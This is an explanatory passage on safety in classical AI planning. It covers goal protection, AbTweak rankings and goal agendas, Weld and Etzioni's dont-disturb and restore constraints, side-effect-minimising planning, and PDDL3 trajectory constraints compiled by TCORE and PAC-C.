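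The experiment shows how the ratio matters in a domain that Knoblock and Yang designed around it, but gives little evidence about which ratio is typical of real problems. They also use the ratio's effect to explain why other comparisons disagreed. Kambhampati had found NONLIN much faster than both rivals in one test, and they reply that his related domains represent only one point on the range of ratios. They argue that one can obtain almost any result by varying the ratio.

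A planner can also keep full protection but delay resolving some threats. In 1993, Smith and Peot showed how to identify threats that the planner can safely ignore until the plan is otherwise complete. In one of their examples, a workshop has to shape, drill and fasten together metal parts. Shaping a part undoes any drilling, and a part cannot be shaped or drilled once it is fastened to another. Shaping every part before drilling or fastening it resolves all of these threats, whatever else is in the plan, so the planner can add those ordering constraints at the end.

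Deciding whether ordering constraints alone can resolve a given set of threats is *NP-complete*, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Smith and Peot therefore also use a faster test. It assumes the worst about how the planner will resolve the other threats, and it misses some threats that the planner could safely postpone. Analysing the threats took less than 10% of planning time on non-trivial problems.

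### Choosing which goals to protect

A planner that uses causal links must still choose which goal to work on first, and a bad choice can make protection harder to maintain. In 1987 the computer scientist Richard Korf called a set of subgoals *serializable* if a planner can achieve them in some order without ever breaking one that it has already achieved. If A, B and C all start on the table, On(B, C) followed by On(A, B) is such an order, and the reverse is not. Strict protection does not hinder a planner that knows a suitable order. The usual methods for solving Rubik's Cube, however, repeatedly disturb pieces that are already in place and then put them back. A planner that never disturbed them would have to find quite different solutions.

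Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, object that SNLP protects facts in whatever order the planner happened to achieve them. A trivial fact achieved early can then restrict the planner's choices about an important one. Their planner, AbTweak, requires someone to rank the preconditions by importance. It first finds a plan that satisfies only the most important ones, then extends the plan to satisfy each lower level in turn. At each level it protects the preconditions of higher levels but not those of the current level.

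Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of protection never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, whatever the ranking. They start from a working plan and remove every step it does not need. The remaining plan also solves the problem at each higher level, where there are fewer preconditions to meet. Removing the steps that are unnecessary at each level gives a series of simpler plans, and the planner can build from the simplest back to the full plan without breaking anything it protects.

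The ranking has a large effect on speed, however. They tested AbTweak on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks there are four kinds of precondition to rank (the position of each disk and whether an object is a peg), which gives 24 possible rankings. Protection reduced processor time in 15 of them when the planner used breadth-first search. These three rankings all put the peg condition first:

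| Ranking of the disks, most important first | Plans examined with protection | Plans examined without |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, large, small | 166 | 550 |
| Large, medium, small | 471 | 471 |
| Small, medium, large | More than 5,000 | 3,142 |

When the disks are ranked from large to small, later refinements never break a protected fact, so protection did not change the search, and the checking added about 15% to processor time. Ranking them from small to large protects the position of the disk that has to move most often. This rules out many short solutions, so the planner has to search much deeper. Yang and colleagues conclude that a planner should protect a goal only against less important ones.

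Their completeness result can also fail if the planner takes other shortcuts, such as the common one of using an action only for its main purpose. For example, a planner may use "push the box through the door" to move the box, but not to move the robot. Yang and colleagues describe a problem in which a robot has to bring a box from Room 6 to Room 4 by way of Room 5. If the ranking puts the robot's location above the box's, then in the first plan the robot goes to Room 5 and pushes the box from there into Room 4. At the next level, the planner takes into account that the box is really in Room 6. Fetching it would take the robot out of Room 5, which breaks a protected fact, and none of the other first-level plans works either, so the planner can never solve this easy problem. Ranking each action's main effects at least as high as its side effects restores completeness.

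AbTweak depends on someone to supply the ranking. Koehler and Hoffmann (2000), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings and their Use in an Agenda-Driven Planning Algorithm*, derive an order for the goals from the action descriptions instead. Take two goals, G and H, and consider every reachable state in which the planner has just achieved G while H is still false. They define two orderings:

- H has a *forced* ordering before G if no plan from any of those states achieves H.
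- H has a *reasonable* ordering before G if no plan from any of those states achieves H without making G false on the way.

A planner that ignores a forced ordering reaches a dead end, while one that ignores a reasonable ordering has to undo goal G and achieve it again. A reasonable ordering therefore identifies cases where protecting G too early would block goal H.

Detecting either ordering exactly is at least as hard as planning, so Koehler and Hoffmann approximate the reasonable ones. They compute a set of facts that can never be true at the same time as G. If every action that adds H without deleting G needs a fact from that set, H has to come first.

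In the blocks world, let G be On(A, B) and H be On(B, C). The only action that adds On(B, C) is Stack(B, C), which requires the hand to be holding B. The hand cannot hold B while A is on it, so On(B, C) must be achieved before On(A, B). The test does not give the reverse ordering, because Stack(A, B) requires B to be clear and the hand to be holding A, and both are possible while B is on C.

Koehler and Hoffmann use these orderings to divide the goals into a sequence of groups called a goal agenda. The planner achieves the first group, then plans from the resulting state for the first two groups together, and so on until all the groups are included. Earlier goals must be true at the end of each stage, but the planner may break them along the way. This can reduce planning time exponentially on some problems. Like a causal link, the ordering is only as reliable as the action descriptions. If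 Holding(B) were missing from the preconditions of Stack(B, C), the planner could treat stacking B on C as possible while A is still on B, and it would miss the ordering.

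## Safety constraints set by the user, 1994 to 2022

A causal link protects a fact because a later step needs it. If a user asks a program to free some disk space, no step of the plan needs the user's thesis, so no causal link protects it, and deleting it may well be the shortest plan. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, proposed that users be able to name conditions the planner must protect whatever the goal. If the planner cannot reach the goal without breaking one of them, it refuses the request. The title refers to a rule in a 1942 Isaac Asimov story that a robot must put the safety of humans above their orders.

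Weld and Etzioni worked at the University of Washington on *softbots*, programs that carry out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer system. In *Building Softbots for UNIX (Preliminary Report)*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) describe a "hands-off" goal, which requires a plan to leave a fact unchanged, and use it to stop an early softbot, Rodney, from deleting files. They had also found that a planner can do damage when the user only wants information. Asked to find a file named core-dump, Rodney could rename paper.tex to core-dump, and the user might then delete it. A separate kind of goal for finding information prevents this.

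### Dont-disturb and restore

Weld and Etzioni define two kinds of constraint. The condition C in a constraint may contain variables, in which case it has one instance for each choice of objects. Write Cθ for an instance, W₀ for the initial state and Wⱼ for the state after the j-th action of an n-step plan. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every instance Cθ,

if Cθ holds in W₀, then Cθ holds in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n.

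A *dont-disturb constraint* protects a condition throughout the plan, but only those instances that were true at the start. If the plan leaves some steps unordered, every possible order must satisfy the constraint.

The other kind, restore(C), is for things that the agent may disturb as long as it puts them back, such as drawers it opens or files it uncompresses. With G for the user's goal, the plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every instance Cθ,

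if Cθ holds in W₀, then either Cθ holds in Wₙ or G entails that Cθ is false.

The last clause exempts the agent when the user has asked for the opposite, for example by requesting an uncompressed copy of a compressed file. Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's goal, and the goal takes priority over restore constraints. The planner therefore rejects a request that it can carry out only by deleting a protected file, but accepts one whose only side effect is leaving a file uncompressed.

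Dont-disturb forbids only new violations. Suppose the constraint is that other users must not be able to read a user's files, but they can already read one of them. The agent does not have to protect that file, but it may not make any other file readable to them.

Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Every protected instance is true in the initial state and stays true as long as nothing changes. Two people can therefore write constraints without consulting each other. Their combined constraints may rule out every useful plan, but the agent is always permitted to do nothing. By contrast, rules that require a condition to be true over some period can contradict each other, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such rules is consistent.

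Weld and Etzioni give the example dont-disturb(P(x) and not P(x)), which they interpret as forbidding any change to P. Under their formal definition, however, this constraint protects nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start. Two separate constraints, one on P(x) and one on not P(x), do have the intended effect and are still consistent.

### Checking an action for harm

To enforce the constraints, Weld and Etzioni extend the threat detection that planners such as UCPOP used for causal links. Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects, E, with each constraint, C. A function called violation(E, C) returns the condition R under which E makes C false. For example, if C is "P or Q" and E makes P false, then R is "Q is false". If E cannot break C, the function returns "false", and there is nothing to resolve. Otherwise the planner has four possible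 responses:

- *Disavow*: if E was already true in the initial state, accept the action.
- *Confront*: if E occurs only under some condition S, accept the action but make S false first.
- *Evade*: accept the action but use regression to ensure that R is false after it.
- *Refuse*: leave the action out and backtrack.

In Weld and Etzioni's main example, the goal is to bring disk use below 90%, and the constraint is

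dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) or file(f))

where f stands for any file. The agent may delete a file only if there is a copy on tape. The planner considers the command "rm paper.tex", after which paper.tex is no longer a file. The violation function returns "paper.tex is not on tape", so the command would do harm only if there is no copy.

The planner cannot disavow the effect, because paper.tex exists at the start. It cannot confront the effect either, because the command deletes the file unconditionally. To evade the harm, it must ensure that paper.tex is on tape after the deletion. The command does not affect tapes, so the copy must exist before the deletion, and the planner adds a step to make one. If it cannot, it rejects the command and looks for another way to free space. If it finds none, it rejects the request.

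The check takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of facts (or negated facts) in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraints. An action with five effects and 100 constraints of two facts each would need only about 1,000 comparisons. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, confronting takes time proportional to the size of S, and evading requires one regression. When the planner has not yet decided which objects an action applies to, the check can be too strict and make the planner miss some valid plans. Weld and Etzioni believe that avoiding this would take exponential time in the worst case.

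The overall effect of refusals on the search is less clear. Each one leaves fewer plans to consider, which can speed up planning. But refusals can also force a much deeper search, as protecting badly ranked facts did in AbTweak, and the planner may never stop. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, developed ways to recognise states from which a forbidden condition is unavoidable. In a large experiment, these methods often did better than simply discarding forbidden states.

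### A gap in the disavow rule

Disavowing an effect is sound when the constraint is a single fact. If an action makes P false, but P was already false at the start, dont-disturb(P) does not protect P. The rule can fail when the constraint contains an "or". Weld and Etzioni do not discuss this case, but it is easy to check by hand.

Take the constraint dont-disturb(P or Q), and suppose that P is false and Q is true at the start. "P or Q" is then true, so the planner has to protect it. The plan has three steps:

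| Step | P | Q | P or Q | Planner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | False | True | True | |
| Make P true | True | True | True | No conflict |
| Make Q false | True | False | True | Evades, because P is true |
| Make P false | False | False | False | Disavows, because P was false at the start |

The last step breaks a condition that held at the start, but the planner accepts it.

This can happen in the disk example. Suppose the tape is blank at the start and the user also wants it blank at the end. The planner can copy paper.tex to the tape, delete it from the disk and then erase the tape, which leaves the user with no copy. The planner disavows the effect of the erasure because paper.tex was not on the tape at the start either. Protecting the causal link does not prevent this, because the tape copy only has to exist until the planner deletes the file. The planner resolves the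 threat to the link by placing the erasure after the deletion.

The remedy is to let the planner disavow an effect only if the relevant instance of the constraint was already false at the start. The planner would then have to evade the harm from erasing the tape by ensuring that paper.tex is still on the disk afterwards. No order of the three steps meets this condition while also keeping a copy when the file is deleted and leaving the tape blank, so the planner would have to free space in some other way.

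Even with this correction, the planner does not protect conditions that become true during the plan. Suppose a robot has to switch off the power to repair a machine, and the constraint is dont-disturb(power off). If the power was on at the start, the constraint protects nothing, and the robot may switch the power back on halfway through the repair. An exclusion test that compared the states immediately before and after each action would detect this. Limiting protection to the initial state also has advantages, such as letting the agent delete temporary files it created.

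### Limits that Weld and Etzioni identified

Weld and Etzioni make the classical assumptions and also require each action's description to list every fact it changes, including facts that follow from others. They consider how to relax the assumptions of a static world and complete information the most important open question.

Their own softbots did not meet these assumptions. Etzioni and colleagues point out that no agent knows the names of all the files it can reach over a network, and that its beliefs go out of date as people log in and out and rename files. In the same year, *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described the safety ideas as preliminary and not yet implemented, so the case for dont-disturb rested on analysis and examples.

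Incomplete information also weakens the constraint, because the formal definition protects an instance only if the agent's description of the initial state entails it. If the agent does not know that a directory contains paper.tex, its description does not entail that paper.tex is a file, so deleting the directory does not count as a violation. To be safe, the agent would have to protect every instance that might be true, or look inside the directory first.

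Dont-disturb also covers only the agent's own actions. Asimov's rule forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, but an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. Weld and Etzioni consider adding a name to each constraint to show whose actions it covers, so that the agent would also try to stop Sam, for example, from deleting his files by mistake. But the agent does not know what Sam is trying to do, so it might put away things he is still using. They expect users would find such an agent extremely annoying. With incomplete information, it might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

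### Constraints or a utility function

A user could instead describe harm with a *utility function*, which ranks states of the world from better to worse. Weld and Etzioni prefer constraints because they let a planner stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking any of them. A planner with a utility function looks for the best plan, and in the worst case it has to examine every possible plan.

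They reject two other alternatives. One is to have the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless, which is computationally intractable. The other is to build an agent that does not plan and to engineer safe reactions into it. Someone would have to do this separately for every goal, and again for every user with a different idea of harm.

Constraints are simpler than utility functions because they do not measure how bad a violation is. Under the file constraint, deleting a shopping list without a backup is just as unacceptable as deleting a thesis, and no goal is urgent enough to justify either. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this difficulty for resources, since a rule against breaking eggs would prevent an agent from making an omelette. They suggest requiring the agent to use as little of a resource as possible, but finding the most economical plan may again require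 examining every plan. They leave open whether a planner can handle such trade-offs without the computationally demanding methods that utility functions need.

Restore constraints are more flexible, because the agent can leave them unsatisfied. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. It then reviews the plan's actions, adds a goal for each thing it has to put back, and extends the plan to achieve as many of these goals as it can. For example, to search old mail, the agent uncompresses the files, searches them and compresses them again. The planner also checks whether the clean-up steps make new messes, since cleaning a kitchen counter can drop crumbs on a clean floor.

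This method does not always find a tidy plan when one exists. If action X makes a permanent mess and action Y does not, the planner may choose X in the first stage and never revisit that choice. Weld and Etzioni report that this did not happen in the cases they looked at, and suggest that most actions on computers and in kitchens are easy to reverse. The planner also returns some plans that violate the formal definition of restore, which permits a mess only when the goal entails it. Any other mess violates the definition, even if every plan would leave it behind.

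### Side effects that nobody listed

Users can write constraints only for the harms they think of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. A designer can penalise the robot for knocking over the vase, but the room contains many other things that the designer may not have considered.

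Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, have the planner change as little as possible, an approach extended in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022). A *fluent* is a fact that actions can change. They define a *fluent side effect* as a fluent whose truth value at the end of the plan differs from its value at the start, unless the goal requires the change. A *fluent-preserving* plan reaches the goal with the fewest such side effects.

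Amodei and colleagues had criticised a similar idea because an agent penalised whenever the world differs from its initial state will try to prevent all change, including natural processes and the actions of other people. Klassen and colleagues reply that this matters less in classical planning, which assumes that nobody else acts during the plan.

Another drawback of counting changes is that it treats all facts alike. Suppose an agent can free enough disk space either by deleting one thesis or by compressing ten old log files. If each file accounts for one changed fact, the fluent-preserving plan deletes the thesis. Someone could weight some facts more heavily, but they would first have to decide which ones matter.

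Klassen and colleagues therefore propose judging a side effect by what it prevents others from doing. The planner receives a list H of goals that other agents may have later, each paired with the agent concerned. A plan has a *goal side effect* if an agent could have reached one of these goals from the initial state but cannot reach it from the state in which the plan ends. Each pair on the list has a weight w, and the planner minimises

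the sum of w over all pairs in H whose goal the agent can no longer reach.

If each weight is the probability that a particular agent will act next and have a particular goal, this minimises the chance of blocking whoever acts next. Klassen and colleagues call the result a *goal-preserving* plan.

A third version covers how other agents intend to reach their goals. A plan has a *policy side effect* if it stops another agent's existing plan from working, even if that agent could still reach its goal in some other way. If a plan avoids policy side effects, the other agent does not have to replan.

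An example with a robot truck shows the difference between blocking an animal's goal and blocking its original plan for reaching that goal. The truck has to drive to a factory and leaves oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, but it would need to clean four to keep every goal reachable, so it has to block at least one. If it cleans one set of squares, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a different route. This blocks one goal and two of the animals' three original plans. If it cleans another set, both of the beaver's routes stay open and only the raccoon is blocked, so the truck blocks one goal and one plan.

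### Turning side effects into costs

The 2021 version uses *soft goals*, which are optional but earn the planner a reward. To find a fluent-preserving plan, the planner gets one soft goal for each fact that the user's goal does not ask for. It earns one point for each of these facts that is the same at the end of the plan as at the start.

The 2022 version converts these rewards into action costs so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve the problem. After reaching the user's goal, the planner takes a special "end" action and can no longer change the world. It must then check off every fact in turn, which costs 0 if the fact is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. The total cost equals the number of side effects, so the lowest-cost plan has the fewest side effects.

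Klassen and colleagues use regression to preserve other agents' plans. They work backward from each agent's goal through the last step of its plan, then the last two steps, and so on, to find the conditions under which some final part of the plan still works. The planner can mark that agent's plan as preserved without penalty if at least one of these conditions holds.

Preserving goals takes more work. The planner saves the state in which its own plan ends. For each listed goal, it tries to find a plan for the other agent from that state, incurs the goal's weight as a penalty if it finds none, and then restores the saved state before trying the next goal. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* (2022) proves that the optimal solutions to all three rewritten problems correspond to the plans with the lowest side-effect scores.

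Klassen and colleagues tested the method on twelve problems, using the truck example and adapted versions of three standard planning domains. In one of these, robots paint floor tiles and cannot stand on a tile once it is painted, so one robot can easily trap another. In another, hoists store crates. The table shows four of the problems, each of which had between two and four possible later goals:

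| Problem | Facts changed, ordinary plan | Facts changed, fluent-preserving plan | Goals blocked, ordinary plan | Goals blocked, fluent-preserving plan | Goals blocked, goal-preserving plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | 17 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Floor painting A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor painting C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage C | 14 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Changing fewer facts did not reliably leave other agents better off. In the truck problem, the fluent-preserving plan still blocked all three goals. In floor painting A, the fluent-preserving plan changed four fewer facts than the ordinary plan but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan did not.

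The results give only limited support for goal-preserving plans. Ordinary planning blocked a goal in just five of the twelve problems, and three of those were the same storage problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. Klassen and colleagues say it is hard to draw conclusions because so much depends on the domain. Goal-preserving planning was also much slower. It took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, not counting the time needed to rewrite the problem, while ordinary planning took about half a second. Tripling the number of objects in the storage problem increased the rewriting time from about 1 second to almost 50.

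### What the planner still has to be told

Methods that minimise side effects do not replace dont-disturb constraints, because they always give the user's goal priority over avoiding side effects. If every way of moving the box breaks the vase, a planner that minimises side effects will break it, while one with a dont-disturb constraint on the vase will not move the box.

Klassen and colleagues also count side effects only at the end of the plan. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of someone who leaves the front door open while they go shopping and locks it when they return. The final state is fine, but anyone could have walked in while they were out. They define a measure that adds up the changes in every state the plan passes through, but leave minimising it to future work.

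The planner needs a list of other agents' goals and a description of what each agent can do to preserve those goals. It also needs the agents' plans if it is to preserve them. The user no longer has to list every condition worth protecting, but someone has to list what other agents may want. This may be easier, since many goals recur. Klassen and McIlraith note that library visitors, for example, are likely to want to check out a book, so an agent could learn such goals from experience. A goal missing from the list still gets no protection, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disrupt it further to keep the listed goals reachable.

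Several methods for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards, need no such list because they preserve the agent's own future options. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can put something on a high shelf, out of shorter agents' reach, without limiting its own options. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) applies this concern for other agents to reinforcement learning, with a setting for how much weight the agent gives them.

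All of these planning methods also need a vocabulary that can describe the harm. If no fact records whether a vase is broken, breaking it does not count as a change. Klassen and colleagues suggest that hand-written planning domains often lack such facts, which may be why classical planning had largely overlooked side effects. Models learned from data may have larger vocabularies, and *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may therefore become an important problem for planners that use them.

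A larger vocabulary does not help if the learned model omits an effect, and minimising side effects can then make matters worse. Suppose a robot can carry the box through the hall, where it will break the vase, or through the kitchen, where it will have to move a chair. The learned model includes the chair but not the vase. A planner that minimises side effects predicts one in the kitchen and none in the hall, so it chooses the hall. A dont-disturb constraint on the vase would not prevent this, because the planner would not predict a violation, but it would not give the planner a reason to prefer the hall either. Minimising predicted changes does give it a reason, because it tends to favour actions whose harmful effects are missing from the model.

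## Constraints on every state of a plan, 1996 to 2026

A dont-disturb constraint lets a user forbid a change, but it cannot express a rule about the order of events or how often they happen. For example, it cannot require a robot to test a valve before using it or to enter a room no more than once. In the 1990s researchers began to write constraints on the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. The International Planning Competition adopted a standard set of these constraints in 2006, and researchers later showed how to rewrite them as ordinary preconditions, effects and goals.

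### Checking a formula one state at a time

In 1996 Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza proposed *temporally extended goals*, which describe all the states of a plan, not just the last one. They wrote these goals in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Their planner searches forward from the initial state and attaches to each state it reaches a formula that the rest of the plan must satisfy.

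The planner updates the formula by *progression*. Write Prog(f, s) for the result of progressing formula f through state s. The main rules are:

- If f is a plain statement about one state, Prog(f, s) is "true" if f holds in s and "false" if it does not.
- Prog(always f, s) = Prog(f, s) and always f
- Prog(eventually f, s) = Prog(f, s) or eventually f

For "and", "or", "not" and "if", the planner progresses each part separately and then simplifies.

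Suppose a robot has to repair a machine that has a cover. The user imposes two rules:

- S: always (the cover is closed or the power is off)
- D: always (if the cover is open, then eventually the cover is closed)

The planner starts with the formula "S and D" and progresses it through each state:

| Action | State afterwards | Formula for the rest of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Closed, power on | S and D |
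| Switch off | Closed, power off | S and D |
| Open the cover | Open, power off | S and D and eventually closed |
| Switch on | Open, power on | False |

In the third row, "closed or off" is true, so S stays the same. The condition in D is now met, so the planner also has to progress "eventually closed". The cover is not closed yet, so this becomes "false or eventually closed", and the requirement to close it carries over to the next state. In the last row, "closed or off" is false, so S becomes "false and S", which makes the whole formula false. If the robot had closed the cover instead, "eventually closed" would have become true and dropped out, leaving "S and D" again.

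A sequence of states starting with s₀ satisfies f exactly when the states after s₀ satisfy Prog(f, s₀). The planner therefore needs no record of the earlier states. Once progression yields false, no continuation can satisfy f, so the planner cuts that branch of the search.

Breaking D never makes the formula false partway through a plan, because the robot could still close the cover later. Bacchus and Kabanza's planner therefore checks at the end of the plan whether the remaining formula would hold if the last state continued forever, and rejects a plan that leaves the cover open. Progression can also increase the amount of searching. If the planner reaches the same state with two different formulas, it has to explore both, because the rest of the plan must meet different requirements in each case.

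### The constraints of PDDL3

Most planners read problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended it for the fifth planning competition with *trajectory constraints*, which are requirements on the whole sequence of states. For a plan that passes through states s₀ to sₙ, with P and Q as conditions on a single state, the main ones are:

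| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| always P | P holds in every state, including s₀ and sₙ |
| sometime P | P holds in at least one state |
| at-most-once P | P holds during at most one unbroken run of states |
| sometime-before P Q | If P holds in sᵢ, then Q holds in some sⱼ with j < i |
| sometime-after P Q | If P holds in sᵢ, then Q holds in some sⱼ with j ≥ i |

Rule D is "sometime-after open closed". Q may become true in the same state as P under sometime-after, but must be true in an earlier state under sometime-before. A plan therefore violates "sometime-before P Q" immediately if P is true at the start.

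For a single condition P, "always P" differs from dont-disturb(P) only if P is false in the initial state. In that case, dont-disturb(P) has no effect, while "always P" makes the problem unsolvable.

The language also has deadlines, such as "always-within t P Q", which requires Q to follow within time t whenever P holds. Unlike full temporal logic, it does not let users nest operators. Gerevini and Long imposed such restrictions partly because the competing teams had little time to adapt their planners. For safety, they let users put constraints in the domain description as well as in individual problems. Every valid plan has to respect some rules, such as legal requirements and operating procedures, that are not physical limits on what an action can do.

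All of these are *hard* constraints, so a plan that breaks one is invalid. A user can instead label a constraint as a *preference* and set a price for breaking it. The planner then minimises a total such as

10 × fuel used + number of violated preferences

This permits the trade-offs that Weld and Etzioni's constraints ruled out, but the way PDDL3 counts violations can produce surprising results. A preference is either satisfied or violated. If "always P" is a preference, breaking it in one state incurs the same penalty as breaking it in fifty, so once a plan has broken it, restoring P does not reduce the penalty. The count also depends on how the preference is written. Gerevini and Long give the example of tourists who should all visit Paris. A single preference that every tourist go there produces one violation however many miss it, while a separate preference for each tourist produces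 one for each tourist who misses it. Only a preference in an action's precondition can be counted more than once, because it counts each time the action occurs while the preference is violated.

Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, showed how to handle preferences with a planner that knows nothing about them. Their program rewrites, or *compiles*, the problem into one with only actions, goals and costs. To do so, it compares each action with each "always" preference and sorts the action into one of three groups. Take an action that makes both a and b false:

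- It is a *violator* of "always (a or b)", because it breaks the condition wherever it occurs.
- It is a *threat* to "always ((b or c) and d)", because whether it breaks the condition depends on c.
- It is *neutral* towards "always d".

The program gives each violator or threat an effect that records the violation. Extra actions at the end of the plan then add the penalty for each violated preference to the total cost, much as Klassen and colleagues later did for side effects.

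### Turning "always" into preconditions

A compiler can prevent violations of a hard constraint, so it doesn't need to assign them a penalty. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) presents TCORE, a program that does this with regression. For each action a and each constraint "always C", TCORE works out what must be true before a for C to be true after it, and adds that condition to a's preconditions. An ordinary planner applies only actions whose preconditions are true, so it cannot choose one that would break C.

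The regression has to allow for *conditional effects*, which occur only in some circumstances. For any fact f,

f holds after a exactly when G⁺ or (f and not G⁻) holds before a

where G⁺ is the condition under which a adds f, and G⁻ is the condition under which a deletes it. To regress a whole formula, TCORE replaces every fact in it with the matching expression on the right. Write R(C, a) for the result.

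Suppose the machine has a reset button. Pressing it clears the fault, and if the machine is in automatic mode, it also turns the power on. The protected condition C is rule S without the "always":

C = closed or not on

Reset does not affect the cover, so "closed" stays as it is. It adds "on" if "auto" is true and never deletes it, so "on" becomes "auto or on". That gives

R(C, Reset) = closed or (not auto and not on)

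This formula becomes a new precondition of Reset. If the cover is open and the machine is in automatic mode, Reset is not applicable. The planner can first close the cover or switch the machine to manual mode, as it would to achieve any other missing precondition. Weld and Etzioni's planner needed a special response, confronting, to find the second solution.

By the same calculation, "switch on" gains the precondition that the cover is closed, and "open the cover" gains the precondition that the power is off. An action that changes neither the cover nor the power gets no new precondition, because regression returns C unchanged and C already holds in any state the planner has reached. TCORE does this once, before the search begins. If C is false in the initial state, it reports that the problem has no solution.

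Bonassi and colleagues state that the compiled problem has a solution exactly when the original does. As with earlier planners, this guarantee covers only the effects listed in the action descriptions. If the description of Reset omits its effect in automatic mode, TCORE adds no precondition, and progression finds no violation either.

### Constraints that need a record of the plan

The other constraints depend on what has happened earlier in the plan. TCORE adds facts to the state that record this, and gives the actions conditional effects that keep the record up to date. For "sometime-before P Q", it adds a fact seen-Q, which becomes true when Q first holds and stays true. It then blocks an action a in any state where

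R(P, a) and not seen-Q

holds, since a would make P true before Q had ever been true. For "at-most-once P", it blocks a where

R(P, a) and seen-P and not P

holds. In such a state P has been true before and is false now, so a would start a second run.

Once a plan has broken an "always", "at-most-once" or "sometime-before" constraint, no later action can undo the violation. TCORE can therefore enforce these three by blocking the actions that would break them, which rules out every plan that begins with the same steps. "Sometime" and "sometime-after" set intermediate goals that an unfinished plan may still meet later, so there is no violating action to block. TCORE instead adds a fact that records whether the plan currently satisfies the constraint and makes that fact part of the goal. For rule D, this fact becomes false when the robot opens the cover and true again when it closes the cover.

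### How well compilation works

The problems from the fifth competition contained preferences but none of these hard constraints, so Bonassi and colleagues made their own. They ran planners on each problem for up to 30 minutes and kept up to five of the plans that satisfied the most preferences. For each plan, they created a new problem in which the preferences it satisfied became hard constraints. This gave 416 problems, each with a solution that an existing planner had found. The test therefore measures how fast a planner finds a plan when the constraints are known to be compatible, but not how it performs when they rule out every plan.

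They solved TCORE's compiled problems with a standard planner called LAMA and compared the results with five other systems. LTL-E and LTL-P compile general temporal logic by way of automata, which are devices that track how much of a formula a plan has satisfied. OPTIC, MIPS-XXL and SGPlan handle PDDL3 constraints directly. Each system had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The table gives the number of problems that the four best systems solved:

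| Domain | TCORE | LTL-E | OPTIC | MIPS-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover (94) | 92 | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Purchasing (98) | 22 | 58 | 9 | 1 |
| Trucks (79) | 78 | 41 | 67 | 29 |
| Production orders (90) | 88 | 78 | 89 | 89 |
| Storage (55) | 31 | 23 | 30 | 13 |
| Total (416) | 311 | 235 | 228 | 143 |

SGPlan solved 50 and LTL-P solved 19. TCORE's advantage over LTL-E probably comes from its smaller compiled problems, which had 21% to 87% fewer facts and ten to a thousand times fewer effects.

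TCORE has to write out a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects before it starts to compile, and on several problems in the purchasing domain it never finished doing so. LTL-E instead works on the general form of the actions, with variables in place of objects.

OPTIC was usually faster than TCORE on the problems it could solve, because it doesn't need a compilation step. OPTIC and SGPlan did poorly on constraints that set intermediate goals, and better when every constraint could be used to prune partial plans. In the production domain, OPTIC solved one more problem than TCORE. A user who only wants to protect conditions may therefore gain less from compilation than one would expect from the totals.

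### Constraints on actions and on numbers

Two plans can pass through the same states by different actions, so a constraint on states cannot distinguish them. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2022) applies the same operators to the names of actions. A user can, for example, forbid a particular truck from taking a particular road, or require it to refuel before driving. The paper also adds two operators, one that requires an action to follow another immediately and one that requires several actions to occur in a given order.

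The PAC-C compiler deletes actions that an "always" constraint forbids outright and, for other constraints, records which of the named actions the plan already contains. It does not use regression, so its guarantee does not depend on the effect lists. If a constraint forbids pressing Reset before closing the cover, no plan will contain those actions in the wrong order, even if the description of Reset is incomplete. However, the user has to know in advance that Reset is dangerous with the cover open and think of every other action that might turn the power on. With a constraint on states, the planner can identify these actions from their descriptions.

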